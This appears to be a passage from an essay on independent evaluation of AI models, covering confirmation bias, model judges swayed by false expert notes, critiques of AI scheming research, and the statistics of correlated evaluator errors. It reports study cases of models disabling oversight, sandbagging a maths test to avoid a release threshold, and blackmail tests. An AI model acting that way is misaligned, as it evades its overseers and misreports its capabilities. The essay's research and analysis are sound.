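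Both models date from 2023, and current models would get many more of these questions right, so the comparison between 71% and 75% is now weak evidence about whether people add anything to a model's judgment. People's confirmation bias is unlikely to have changed so quickly. Better models could make it less harmful, because there would be fewer wrong answers to believe, or more harmful, because the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot. The participants were also not experts, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker where evaluation is easier, for instance when experts do the judging.

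They also raise the concern that a model's answer can influence people who haven't seen it but can guess what it would be. A developer's conclusions can influence outside evaluators in the same way. An evaluator who hasn't read the developer's safety report but knows that the model launches next week can guess its conclusions.

### Model judges that can check the facts

Evaluators increasingly use model judges because there is too much material for people to read. Some of these judges have tools, so they can run a program or open a database to check whether another model did what it was supposed to do. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges rely on what they find.

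The researchers used five datasets of work by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The tasks involved searching the web, organising files, changing databases, using a command line and fixing software bugs. For each task, the researchers knew from a separate check whether the agent had succeeded. Four models served as judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

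Each judge assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with only one change, a short note in the judge's instructions claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The judge could still inspect everything. The table shows the results for cases where the judge's original verdict was right and the note was therefore false.

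| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Accuracy if every correct verdict meets a false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |

The judge that was most accurate without notes was the least accurate with them. An evaluator who chooses a model judge by its accuracy on tests without notes could therefore pick the one that is easiest to mislead.

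In their summary, Brown and colleagues say false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. For individual pairs of judge and dataset, the figure ranged from 3% to 77%, although the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 looks the most robust, but in two of the datasets it was judging its own work, which models may favour. On the other three datasets, false notes overturned 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Opus 4.7.

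A much weaker note, supposedly from someone who had only glanced at the work and wasn't sure, overturned about 8% of correct verdicts. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. If a judge gives the right verdict on a difficult task two times in three, the majority of three runs will be wrong about a quarter of the time even without a note. Chance is much less likely to explain the 26% of correct verdicts that the stronger note overturned across all the judges.

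The researchers sorted the harmful reversals into three types. In the most common, which they called over-trust, the judge found the right answer and then abandoned it. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 were there both with and without the note. With the note, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success but still marked the task as failed, deferring to the expert.

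Under-investigation meant that the judge stopped looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge checked the real database, discovered this, and gave the work 25 out of 100. With a note claiming the work was complete, the judge stopped at the made-up table and gave it 95. Hallucination meant that the judge invented a reason for its verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, but then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder that the real check would ignore.

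Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful reversals by one Claude judge and 75% by the other, while the causes were more evenly mixed for the two downloadable models. A panel of three models assigned these causes. Because the study was testing whether models can judge reliably, the researchers also had three people sort 97 of the reversals without seeing the panel's labels. The majority label was over-trust for 73%, under-investigation for 18% and hallucination for 9%. The panel agreed with the people on about three quarters of the cases but chose the hallucination label nearly three times as often. Over-trust seems to have been the main problem, but the other shares are rough.

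The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they took more investigative steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the downloadable models did so less often (−0.12 and −0.27). Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a strong judge to look harder won't fix the problem. That may be right, but the judges chose how many steps to take, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the number. Difficult tasks probably take longer and also leave more room for doubt. A judge may also take more steps because its evidence conflicts with the note. In the case of the 200 customer records, the judge found that the records were all there, noticed that this contradicted the expert, and counted them again.

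### Confirmation bias or deference to authority

Brown and colleagues call this effect confirmation bias, but the judges had no existing belief about the work to favour when they read the note. They may instead have deferred to an expert, which is often sensible.

If a judge is right 75% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the odds are 3 to 1 that the expert is right when they disagree about whether a task succeeded. The judge should therefore change its verdict. Unlike the researchers, the judges did not know that the notes were false. Deference becomes a mistake when the judge has much better evidence than usual. If counting the records in a database gives the right verdict 99% of the time, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the count when the expert disagrees with it, so the judge should keep its verdict. The judge was therefore clearly wrong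 to defer in the case of the customer records, but it may not have been wrong to defer where the evidence was ambiguous.

Other results also suggest deference. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 was given a list of errors and had to mark which ones a failed piece of work contained. The researchers added a note claiming that the work contained all of them. When the note cited a human expert, the judge marked 80% of the errors it had otherwise left unmarked, compared with 38% when the note cited an earlier model judge. The note had the most effect when placed in the judge's standing instructions, and about half as much in the middle of the record the judge was reading.

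However, a note that gave no source still led the judge to mark 62% of the remaining errors, so authority can't be the whole explanation. Some judges also interpreted the same evidence differently, much as the students in the death penalty experiment did. In one task, an agent had to identify instruments in a museum's collection and called one of them a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge found this out both with and without the note, but it accepted the answer as close enough without the note and failed the work as incorrect with it. A person who did this would be showing confirmation bias in the ordinary sense, even if someone else had given them the belief a minute earlier.

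The evidence therefore suggests a mixture of deference and confirmation bias, and the right remedy depends on the balance between them. If the problem is deference, evaluators can largely solve it by hiding other people's verdicts from the judge. That will not be enough if judges also favour expectations they formed themselves, for instance from the name of the model they are judging. The experiment tested only expectations that came from a note.

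A simpler remedy is to warn the judge that earlier verdicts might be unreliable and tell it to reach its own conclusion. When the researchers added one line saying this to Sonnet 4.6's instructions, false notes overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. But true notes also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%.

Brown and colleagues emphasise this loss because it is bigger than the gain in percentage points. But Sonnet 4.6 gets about 75 of 100 tasks right without a note, so it has many more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a note then contradicts every verdict, the judge loses 13 or 14 correct verdicts and fixes 7 or 8 wrong ones, a net loss of about 6. With the warning, it loses about 4 and fixes 3, which cuts the net loss to about 1. The warning may work less well in practice, since the people who wrote it knew exactly what kind of note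 the judge would see. Three other, more elaborate remedies, including a second model pass to check for unsupported failures, reduced harmful reversals less than the warning did.

Some of the lost corrections were valuable. About a third of the helpful reversals happened because the note prompted the judge to find new evidence. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked automated visitors. Without a note, the judge accepted the claim. When given a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page, which did not list the film. Expecting failure can lead to a better search as well as a worse verdict, so an outside evaluator who suspects that a developer's claim is false may find useful evidence even if the suspicion began as a prejudice.

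### Evaluators who expect to find danger

On four of the five datasets, notes predicting failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes predicting success (61% versus 34% on the database tasks). This matters for safety tests in which a model judge looks for bad behaviour, because the judge's instructions often describe that behaviour in advance. Sonnet 4.6 marked 22–24% of the remaining errors even when the note only asked it to check for them. This part of the experiment had no answer key, so some of those errors may have been real, but the result is still a reason for evaluators to word their questions carefully.

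People can expect danger too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), the UK AISI report that criticised blackmail tests and similar experiments, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users do not want. Summerfield and his colleagues work for an outside evaluator, so their criticism applies to their own field.

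The ape research seemed to succeed at first. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as a new phrase for something she had no word for. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, reported that Koko had learned more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many researchers thought they would soon be able to talk to apes.

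Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that a chimpanzee could learn language, and imagined taking his own, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa as an interpreter. But he also recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated *give*, *orange*, *me* and *eat*. He seemed to be making signs until someone gave him an orange, rather than using grammar. After Terrace published his results, funding for ape language research collapsed.

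Summerfield and colleagues think four things misled the ape-language researchers: excitement about an astonishing idea, few safeguards against their own bias, reliance on anecdotes without proper comparisons, and no clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar problems in research on AI scheming. Many of its best-known findings are striking transcripts, and researchers often describe them in terms of what a model wants or understands.

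An anecdote can mislead readers who don't know how many attempts it was drawn from. Suppose a model produces something that looks like scheming in 1% of runs, purely by chance. A team that runs 100 tests has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If the team publishes that transcript without mentioning the other 99 runs, readers can't tell whether the behavior is a pattern or an accident. Washoe's "water bird" has the same problem. She might have been naming the water and then the bird, and without a record of her other sign combinations, nobody can tell how often two signs would fit by chance.

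The lack of comparisons is just as serious. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model to achieve a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, at all costs. The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and in some runs it disabled a system for overseeing it. The model could have been scheming, or it could have been following an unusually forceful instruction. Running the same test without that instruction would help to distinguish the two explanations. Some experiments did include a comparison. In one of these, a model did worse at mathematics after reading that a score above 50% would prevent its release than it did without that information, and it mentioned the need to do badly in its written reasoning.

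There are several replies to this criticism besides the defence that one finds the worst behaviour by looking for it. A researcher who helped to start this line of work largely accepted the call for more rigour, and understood the main criticism to be that the work was preliminary rather than bad. The comparison with apes also has limits. Summerfield and colleagues themselves give reasons to think that AI scheming is possible: training can reward the wrong behaviour, human writing is full of schemes for models to imitate, and models already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them. They argue for better methods because they take the risk seriously. Their review covers evidence only up to mid-2025, so it cannot establish how later models behave. Some later tests use better methods, such as Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, which included comparison runs.

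*Lessons from a Chimp* argues from history and does not measure how far the expectations of researchers who study AI scheming have changed their results. It is persuasive on the narrower point that people can be as strongly invested in finding something alarming or amazing as a company is in finding nothing. Terrace's role also complicates the case for outside evaluators. He had wanted Nim to succeed, so he was not a neutral outsider, and he changed his mind because he had recorded everything, including the unimpressive sessions.

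An evaluator who expects danger can still provide useful evidence, but their finding that a model is safe is stronger evidence than their alarm. If they raise the alarm about 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 (95 divided by 50), which is weak evidence of danger. Finding nothing wrong, however, is ten times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. For a developer that expects safety, the numbers might be reversed, with alarms about 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Its alarms would then be much stronger evidence than its reassurances. Most published evaluations report the result the evaluator expected, which is the weaker kind of evidence. Developers report that their models are acceptably safe, and researchers who worry about scheming report that they have found it.

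## Four kinds of independence and the argument for outside evaluators

People who call for independent evaluation of AI systems can mean four things. Independence of interest means the evaluator neither gains nor loses from the result. Independence of expectation means the evaluator does not know which result people expect or have already reached. Independence of method means the evaluator uses different tests, tools or data from the developer's. Independence of error means that when one source is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong than usual. Suppose an outside evaluator misjudges one model in ten overall. If its errors are independent of the developer's, it will misjudge about one in ten of the models that the developer has misjudged. If it misjudges half of those models, the two probably share a source of error.

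A reader can check independence of interest, expectation and method by looking at the contract, the briefing and the tests. Independence of errors is harder to check, because errors can be found only when somebody learns the truth about the model in another way. People ask for separate funding, secrecy about earlier results and new methods largely because they hope these will make errors independent. Each can help, but none guarantees that errors will be independent.

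### Arrangements that have one kind without another

Suppose a developer pays a contractor to run the developer's usual hacking tests on a code-named model and doesn't reveal what score it expects. The contractor has independence of expectation, but it wants another contract, and any fault in the tests will also affect its results. Hiding the expected score gives some protection against the financial interest, because a contractor that wants to please the developer has to know which result the developer would like. In safety testing, though, most contractors could guess that the developer hopes for a low score.

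Suppose a nonprofit takes no money from the developer but reads the developer's report and reuses its harness. The nonprofit has independence of interest, but any fault in the harness will affect both scores, and the nonprofit will have little reason to question its own score if it matches the developer's.

Two rival institutes can make the same error even if each designs its own tasks, hasn't seen the other's results, and would be glad to prove the other wrong. This can happen if both use the same AI model as a judge. If the system being evaluated solves 60% of each institute's tasks and the judge fails to recognise one success in four, both institutes will report about 45%. Readers would naturally treat agreement between rivals as strong confirmation, even though the shared judge made both figures too low.

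A developer could also ask a second internal team to write its own tests without showing it the first team's results. The team's members may own shares in the company, so they lack independence of interest, but they are still more likely than the nonprofit to discover a faulty harness.

| Arrangement | Interest | Expectation | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor that doesn't know the expected result and runs the developer's tests | No | Yes | No | Not if the tests are faulty |
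| Unpaid nonprofit that knows the result and reuses the harness | Yes | No | No | Not if the harness is faulty |
| Rival institutes with their own tasks and the same model judge | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not if the judge is faulty |
| Internal team with its own tests and no sight of earlier results | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

Errors can also be independent when nothing else is. If one team runs a sound test twice on fresh random tasks, an unlucky draw in the first run doesn't make one in the second more likely.

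### Three purposes of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation, and these provide different kinds of independence.

In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests with the same prompts and scoring, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the claim that the model is safe. This adds a second reader but not an independent method, and the assessors' expectations aren't independent either if they have seen the developer's results. A rerun may still expose mistakes in how the developer carried out a test, which a review of the design would miss. A review of the reasoning can reveal confirmation bias, where the developer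 used supportive data and dismissed the rest.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors rarely rerun everything and mostly choose results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means they don't look for faults that produced the expected result.

In robustness assessments, outsiders choose their own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. Because their methods are independent, these assessments offer the best chance of independent errors, but the outsiders may not be independent in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer's own staff can do this work if they are separate enough from the original testers. It also suggests giving people who attack the safeguards a list of known weaknesses so that they don't repeat earlier work, but this list shows them where the developer has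 looked and what it found.

Supplementation means outside experts help with the developer's own assessment, for example when biosecurity specialists design its tests. They add knowledge and sometimes new methods, but their role is not to check the developer's claims. A developer that presents this help as outside scrutiny overstates how independent its assessment is.

The Frontier Model Forum considers independent judgment a feature of a good assessment, but it defines all three purposes of assessment without mentioning who pays.

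### The argument and its premises

The usual argument for outside evaluators has six premises:

1. Developers expect a favourable result.
2. That expectation skews their testing.
3. Outsiders do not share the expectation.
4. Outsiders have the access and skill to gather telling evidence.
5. Outsiders' errors differ from the developer's.
6. Those who decide will heed what outsiders find.

If all six are true, requiring outside evidence should bring decisions closer to the truth. Even if some are false, outsiders could still be useful, for instance by catching ordinary mistakes by an unbiased developer. But that would be an argument for more checking in general, which insiders could also do.

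### Developers' expectations and their tests

A developer's team usually has good reason to expect its model to pass, and it controls the whole evaluation process. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complaining that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

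One objection is that AI companies also employ people to look for danger. Anthropic researchers designed the blackmail tests, and they were unlikely to expect good behaviour, so a developer's staff don't all share one expectation. But release decisions depend most on the staff who test the model against the company's threshold, and their expectations may be quite different from those of colleagues who publish research on alarming behaviour.

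A team with good reason to expect a favourable result can still test poorly, because its confidence makes it less likely to notice the one model that doesn't perform as expected.

The evidence that expectations skew testing comes from studies of students, software testers and freelancers by Wason, Teasley, Recchia and their colleagues. Trying harder to prove oneself wrong may not correct this. *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth* (Cowley and Byrne, 2005) describes a 1996 experiment in which Poletiek told people working on Wason's number task to try to get their own hypothesis rejected. They proposed more sets of numbers that broke their hypothesized rule, but they usually expected to hear that these sets didn't fit the real rule either, which would have supported their hypothesis. In all, 86% of their tests were attempts at confirmation.

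Developers who rely on preregistration rather than willpower are only partly protected from bias. The team that runs a test usually also writes the plan, with the same expectation in mind, and no plan covers every odd transcript or broken task. Expectations therefore probably skew developers' tests to some degree, but experiments on students and freelancers cannot show how much.

### When people judge their own arguments as someone else's

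The best evidence that outsiders might do better comes from an experiment that tricked its participants. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), 237 people answered five logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and explained their choices. They then saw each problem again with an answer and an explanation attributed to "another participant", and could change their minds.

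For one problem, the experimenters told participants that they had chosen a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as another person's. About half of the participants later said they had noticed and were excluded. Of the remaining 108, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

In a second experiment with 174 new people, participants first gave a quick answer and then had to justify it, with a chance to change it. The swap came after that. Among the 86 who didn't notice it, the results were:

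| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant dropped the answer while justifying it | 20% | 24% |
| Participant rejected the argument as "someone else's" | 69% | 43% |

When participants justified their own answers, they were no more likely to drop wrong ones than right ones. When they thought the arguments were someone else's, they rejected more of both the good and the bad ones, but especially the bad. They were then about 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one (69 divided by 43). This is modest evidence for using outside evaluators, and an outsider as critical as these participants would also reject many sound arguments.

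Excluding the half of participants who said they noticed the swap is a serious limitation. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had got the manipulated problem right said they noticed, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, raises the possibility that some of the others weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Professional evaluators are probably more like the people who noticed. But only about a third of those who claimed to have noticed could identify the right problem, so the experimenters may have excluded many people whom the trick had fooled.

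A more important difficulty in applying the result to AI evaluation is that the participants were not neutral, because they believed they had already given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement explains the extra care, since people check an argument only superficially when they accept its conclusion, whoever wrote it. Participants who had been wrong also saw the right answer presented as their own, and some may have kept it because it looked better. The experiment therefore gives much more support to using evaluators who doubt a developer's claim than to using just any outside evaluator.

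Cowley and Byrne separated these possibilities more directly. They asked people to test the hypothesis of an imaginary man, Peter, who thought that the rule in Wason's task was even numbers going up in twos. Sixteen people who knew the real rule, and so knew that Peter was wrong, tried to refute his hypothesis in 90% of their tests. Another 16 who didn't know the rule did so in only 22%. In a second experiment, people tried to refute Peter's poor hypothesis more readily than a poor one of their own, so being an outsider helps somewhat. But having a reason to think the claim was false helped far more. An evaluator of a new AI model is usually in the position of the group that didn't know the rule.

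### Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes the theory behind these experiments, which is that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and judge each other's arguments. Someone who wants to persuade looks for arguments on their own side and can stop at the first plausible one, since the listener will object if it is weak. The listener needs to be more careful to avoid being misled. On this view, confirmation bias arises when people produce arguments, and it does little harm when people who disagree but all want the truth argue with one another, because each person builds the case for one answer and the others test it.

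In Wason's card problem, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, while groups have reached 80%. According to Mercier and Sperber, transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them. However, anyone can recognise the right answer to the card problem once they have heard the explanation. It is much harder to settle by argument whether a model that failed at an attack could have succeeded with better tools.

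The theory also predicts when outside evaluation will fail. If everyone in a group already agrees, each member adds another argument for the shared view, nobody challenges these arguments, and the group becomes more confident. An outside evaluator who trained in the developer's field, admires its work and has read its conclusions could increase the developer's confidence in this way. A panel of evaluators who all expect danger would likewise become more confident that the system is dangerous.

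The death penalty experiment looks like a problem for the theory, because the students were judging other people's studies and were still biased. Mercier and Sperber reply that the students already had an opinion and were producing arguments to defend it. That is plausible, though it makes the theory harder to refute. If they are right, a strongly opinionated outsider may be good at finding flaws in a developer's case but bad at judging how much those flaws matter.

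*What is the Function of Reasoning?* disputes the evolutionary part of the theory, arguing that people do not gain an evolutionary advantage by convincing others of their own beliefs. The case for outside evaluators depends only on the finding that people are more critical of claims they doubt than of their own, whatever the origin of the difference.

The argument for outside evaluators assumes that they do not share the developer's expectation, which is true of only some of them. A developer or regulator can make this more likely by choosing evaluators who have reasons to doubt the expected result, or by hiding that result from them.

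### The case for internal evaluation

Outsiders sometimes know things a developer does not. The Frontier Model Forum cites highly specialised or classified subjects, and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent showed that a government team with the right skills can find vulnerabilities. But developers have a strong case for doing most of the testing themselves.

The people who trained a model know which tools help it perform best, where earlier versions failed and what a strange result probably means. At a workshop described by Stanford HAI, Victoria Westerhoff, who led the Microsoft team that attacked the company's own AI products to test them, said that understanding a product well helps in understanding its potential harms.

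Insiders are also faster. They can test a model during training, report a problem the same day and test the repair the next. Outsiders have to agree on terms, read documentation and perhaps build new tests, and the developer may have changed the model by the time they finish. Insiders are already present early on, when advice on a test's design is most valuable because the developer can still change the design.

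Security is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. Testers may need a version of the model with fewer safeguards to measure what it could do in the wrong hands, and details of how the safeguards work to test them properly. Every extra organisation that holds such a model or these details is another place someone could steal them from. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving outsiders only what they need. It also points out that few organisations can do this work securely and well, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare.

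The developer's advantages can outweigh its bias. Suppose that a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks at its best, and that the danger threshold is 50%. The developer's team expects a low score and gives up early, but its tools are so good that it still reaches 52%. An outside team has no expectation, but it has only four days and a basic harness, and it reaches 40%. Bias lowered the developer's result by 8 points, while limited time and tools lowered the outside team's by 20. The outside team wrongly clears the model, and anyone who trusts that team more because it is independent will be worse off. Weak testing nearly always underestimates dangerous capabilities.

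This is a good argument against relying on brief outside tests, but a weaker one against outside evaluation in general, because more time and better access would narrow the gap, and embedded assessors can work with the developer's own tools. Outsiders can also review the design of a test or the reasoning in a safety report without access to the model. Having insiders gather most of the evidence and informed outsiders challenge it would use the insiders' knowledge and resemble the division of labour that Mercier and Sperber describe.

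Another weakness of the security argument is that the developer usually decides what the minimum is. A company can sincerely believe that an evaluator doesn't need something that would have exposed a mistake. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the resources it runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to models. In the twelve AI evaluation projects they studied, all concerned with Africa, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence. This follows partly from the paper's definition, which requires that evaluators can run and repeat tests without anyone else's approval. Still, the premise about access isn't met if an evaluator can ask any question but can't run the test.

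### Whether outsiders make different mistakes

An evaluator with its own tasks, tools and people will probably avoid some of the developer's mistakes and make some of its own. The Frontier Model Forum cites METR and Apollo Research as examples of organisations with distinctive methods, and says agreement between evaluators who used different methods should increase confidence.

But evaluations often share parts that readers don't notice. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. According to Adan and colleagues, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. The Kenyan tasks were a real addition, but a fault in how the leading institutes ran or scored the models could still have affected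 the results on those tasks.

Evaluators can also share model judges. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) warn that when two models agree that an answer is balanced, an expert may still disagree with both. In their tests on news reporting, ordinary models matched expert opinion on the quality of sources less well than judges that followed standards drawn up with experts. Goldfarb and colleagues work for Forum AI, which builds such judges, so they have an interest in this result. Their warning also applies to their own product, because if every evaluator adopted the same expert standards, they would all share any error in those standards.

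Defenders of outside evaluation can reply that it is useful even if the two sides' errors aren't completely independent. When the errors overlap only partly, some mistakes are made by only one side, though how much this helps depends on the degree of overlap. Evaluators can also reduce the overlap by rebuilding the parts most likely to be faulty and by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts against human experts. This is realistic, but evaluators need to know what they share, and readers can't tell what two institutes share if both publish only their scores.

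### Whether decision-makers listen

Outside evidence cannot improve a decision if decision-makers ignore it. There is some reason to hope they won't. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how they rated the arguments. Participants in the death penalty studies also moved towards the evidence they received, even when they thought poorly of it.

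The main objection is that the developer often decides what to do with an outside evaluation. Its staff may search an unwelcome report for faults, as Edwards and Smith's participants did with arguments they disliked. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, told the workshop described by Stanford HAI that auditors have little protection against retaliation and that the companies they audit face little accountability. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors' recommendations can inform the developer's decision, which leaves the developer free to reject them.

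Publishing an outsider's findings partly addresses this, because governments, customers and other researchers can then see what the developer chose to ignore. It also helps if the developer commits in advance to what it will do if an outsider finds that a model is over the threshold. Neither step ensures that anyone reads the findings carefully. Mercier and Sperber expect a source's standing to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, even if it doesn't change their judgment once they have made the effort.

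Independence of interest can make an evaluation more credible without making it much more accurate. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a company cannot credibly evaluate its own products, just as it cannot audit its own accounts, and that evaluators must be visibly independent. An internal team that doesn't know the expected result and uses its own tests might well produce a more accurate answer than an unpaid nonprofit using the developer's harness. But people outside the company have few ways to check that the internal team didn't know the expected result, so they may give its report less attention.

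## What a second source adds when errors are shared

When an outside evaluator agrees with a developer that a model is safe, the second report should add less to people's confidence the more often the two would be wrong together. Yet people tend to treat the matter as settled once the two agree.

### Two reports on one model

Suppose an evaluator must report whether a model is below a danger threshold. If the model is below it, the evaluator reports "below threshold" 95% of the time. If the model is above it, the evaluator still reports "below threshold" 30% of the time because of weak prompting or a small budget. The likelihood ratio of that report is 95 divided by 30, or about 3.2. By Bayes' rule, a reader who started at even odds should now put the odds at 3.2 to 1 that the model is below the threshold, a probability of 76%.

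A second evaluator with the same error rates then also reports "below threshold". If the two evaluators' errors are independent, both will report this about 90% of the time for a model below the threshold (95% × 95%) and 9% of the time for a model above it (30% × 30%). In that case, the likelihood ratio rises to 10 and the probability that the model is below the threshold rises to 91%.

Evaluators who share a harness or a way of thinking probably have correlated errors. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. If each evaluator has the same chance *p* of reporting "below threshold" and the correlation is *r*, then:

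**chance that both report "below threshold" = p² + r × p × (1 − p)**

At a correlation of 0.6, the sum is 0.9025 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 93.1%, for a model below the threshold and 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 21.6%, for a model above it.

| Evidence | Chance if the model is below | Chance if the model is above | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "below" report | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 76% |
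| Two, independent errors | 90.25% | 9% | 10.0 | 91% |
| Two, error correlation 0.6 | 93.1% | 21.6% | 4.3 | 81% |

When the evaluators' errors are correlated, the second report adds 5 percentage points instead of 15. If the first evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model, the second does the same 72% of the time, compared with 30% if their errors were independent.

If the second evaluator instead reports "above threshold", the probability that the model is below falls from 76% to 18%, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.6. If the correlation is the same for safe and dangerous models, it makes disagreements rarer by the same proportion for both, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. An outside evaluator that shares most of a developer's errors therefore adds little by agreeing but a lot by disagreeing, although it will seldom disagree when it should.

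### A lean towards the expected result

Now suppose the evaluator is biased. Half the time it reports "below threshold" whatever the test shows, perhaps because it explains away high scores. The other half, it reports what it found, with the same error rates as before.

| Report | Chance if the model is below | Chance if the model is above | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Below", unbiased evaluator | 95% | 30% | 3.2 in favour of "below" |
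| "Below", biased evaluator | 97.5% | 65% | 1.5 in favour of "below" |
| "Above", unbiased evaluator | 5% | 70% | 14 in favour of "above" |
| "Above", biased evaluator | 2.5% | 35% | 14 in favour of "above" |

The bias adds favourable reports for both safe and dangerous models, so a favourable report is weaker evidence of safety. From even odds, it now raises the probability that the model is below the threshold to only 60%. Unfavourable reports come only from the half of cases where the evaluator reports what it found. This halves their number for safe and dangerous models alike, so each one is as strong evidence as before.

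Real bias is unlikely to be this simple. If an evaluator sometimes raised false alarms to look rigorous, its unfavourable reports would also be weaker evidence.

Adding evaluators helps little if they all share the source of the bias. Suppose several of them use one harness, and there is a 50% chance that it has a fault that makes every model look weak. One favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as above. Three unanimous reports have a ratio of 1.8, but ten have a ratio of 1.6. The ratio falls because, with a sound harness, ten evaluators of a safe model would all report "below threshold" only about 60% of the time, since each makes a mistake one time in 20, so perfect agreement among ten is partly a sign of the fault. If their errors were independent, ten unanimous reports would have a ratio of about 100,000.

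### The effective number of sources

When evaluators produce scores, readers often average them. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent sources would give an average as precise as the one from *n* correlated sources:

**effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent sources. As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at 0.5 even a thousand sources would count as fewer than two.

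The formula comes from the variance, the usual measure of scatter. If each source's error has variance *v* and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* sources has variance (*v* ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), while the average of *m* independent sources has variance *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number. If single scores are typically off by 8 points, the average of five independent scores is typically off by 3.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five scores is typically off by 6.2, and adding more evaluators cannot bring that below 5.7.

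Even this is too optimistic when all the sources have the same constant bias. In the earlier hacking example, a faulty harness lowered the model's scores by 15 points and chance moved each score by about 5 more, so a single score is typically off by 15.8 points and the average of five by 15.2. The formula still counts the five scores as five full sources, because it measures only how errors vary together, and here the random errors are independent and the shared error is constant.

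### Whether varied evidence confirms more strongly

Philosophers use the term "variety-of-evidence thesis" for the intuitive claim that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly (Claveau and Grenier, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, 2018). Evidence can be diverse because its sources are unreliable for different reasons, or because it concerns different consequences of the hypothesis.

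Bovens and Hartmann showed in 2002 and 2003 that the thesis sometimes fails. They assumed that an unreliable source gives answers at random. Suppose an instrument has a one in five chance of working. A working instrument is always right, and a broken one gives a positive result a quarter of the time, whatever the truth. Two positive results from this one instrument are 5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. One positive result from each of two such instruments is only 4 times as likely. A broken instrument would give two positives just one time in 16, so a repeated positive is good evidence that the instrument works.

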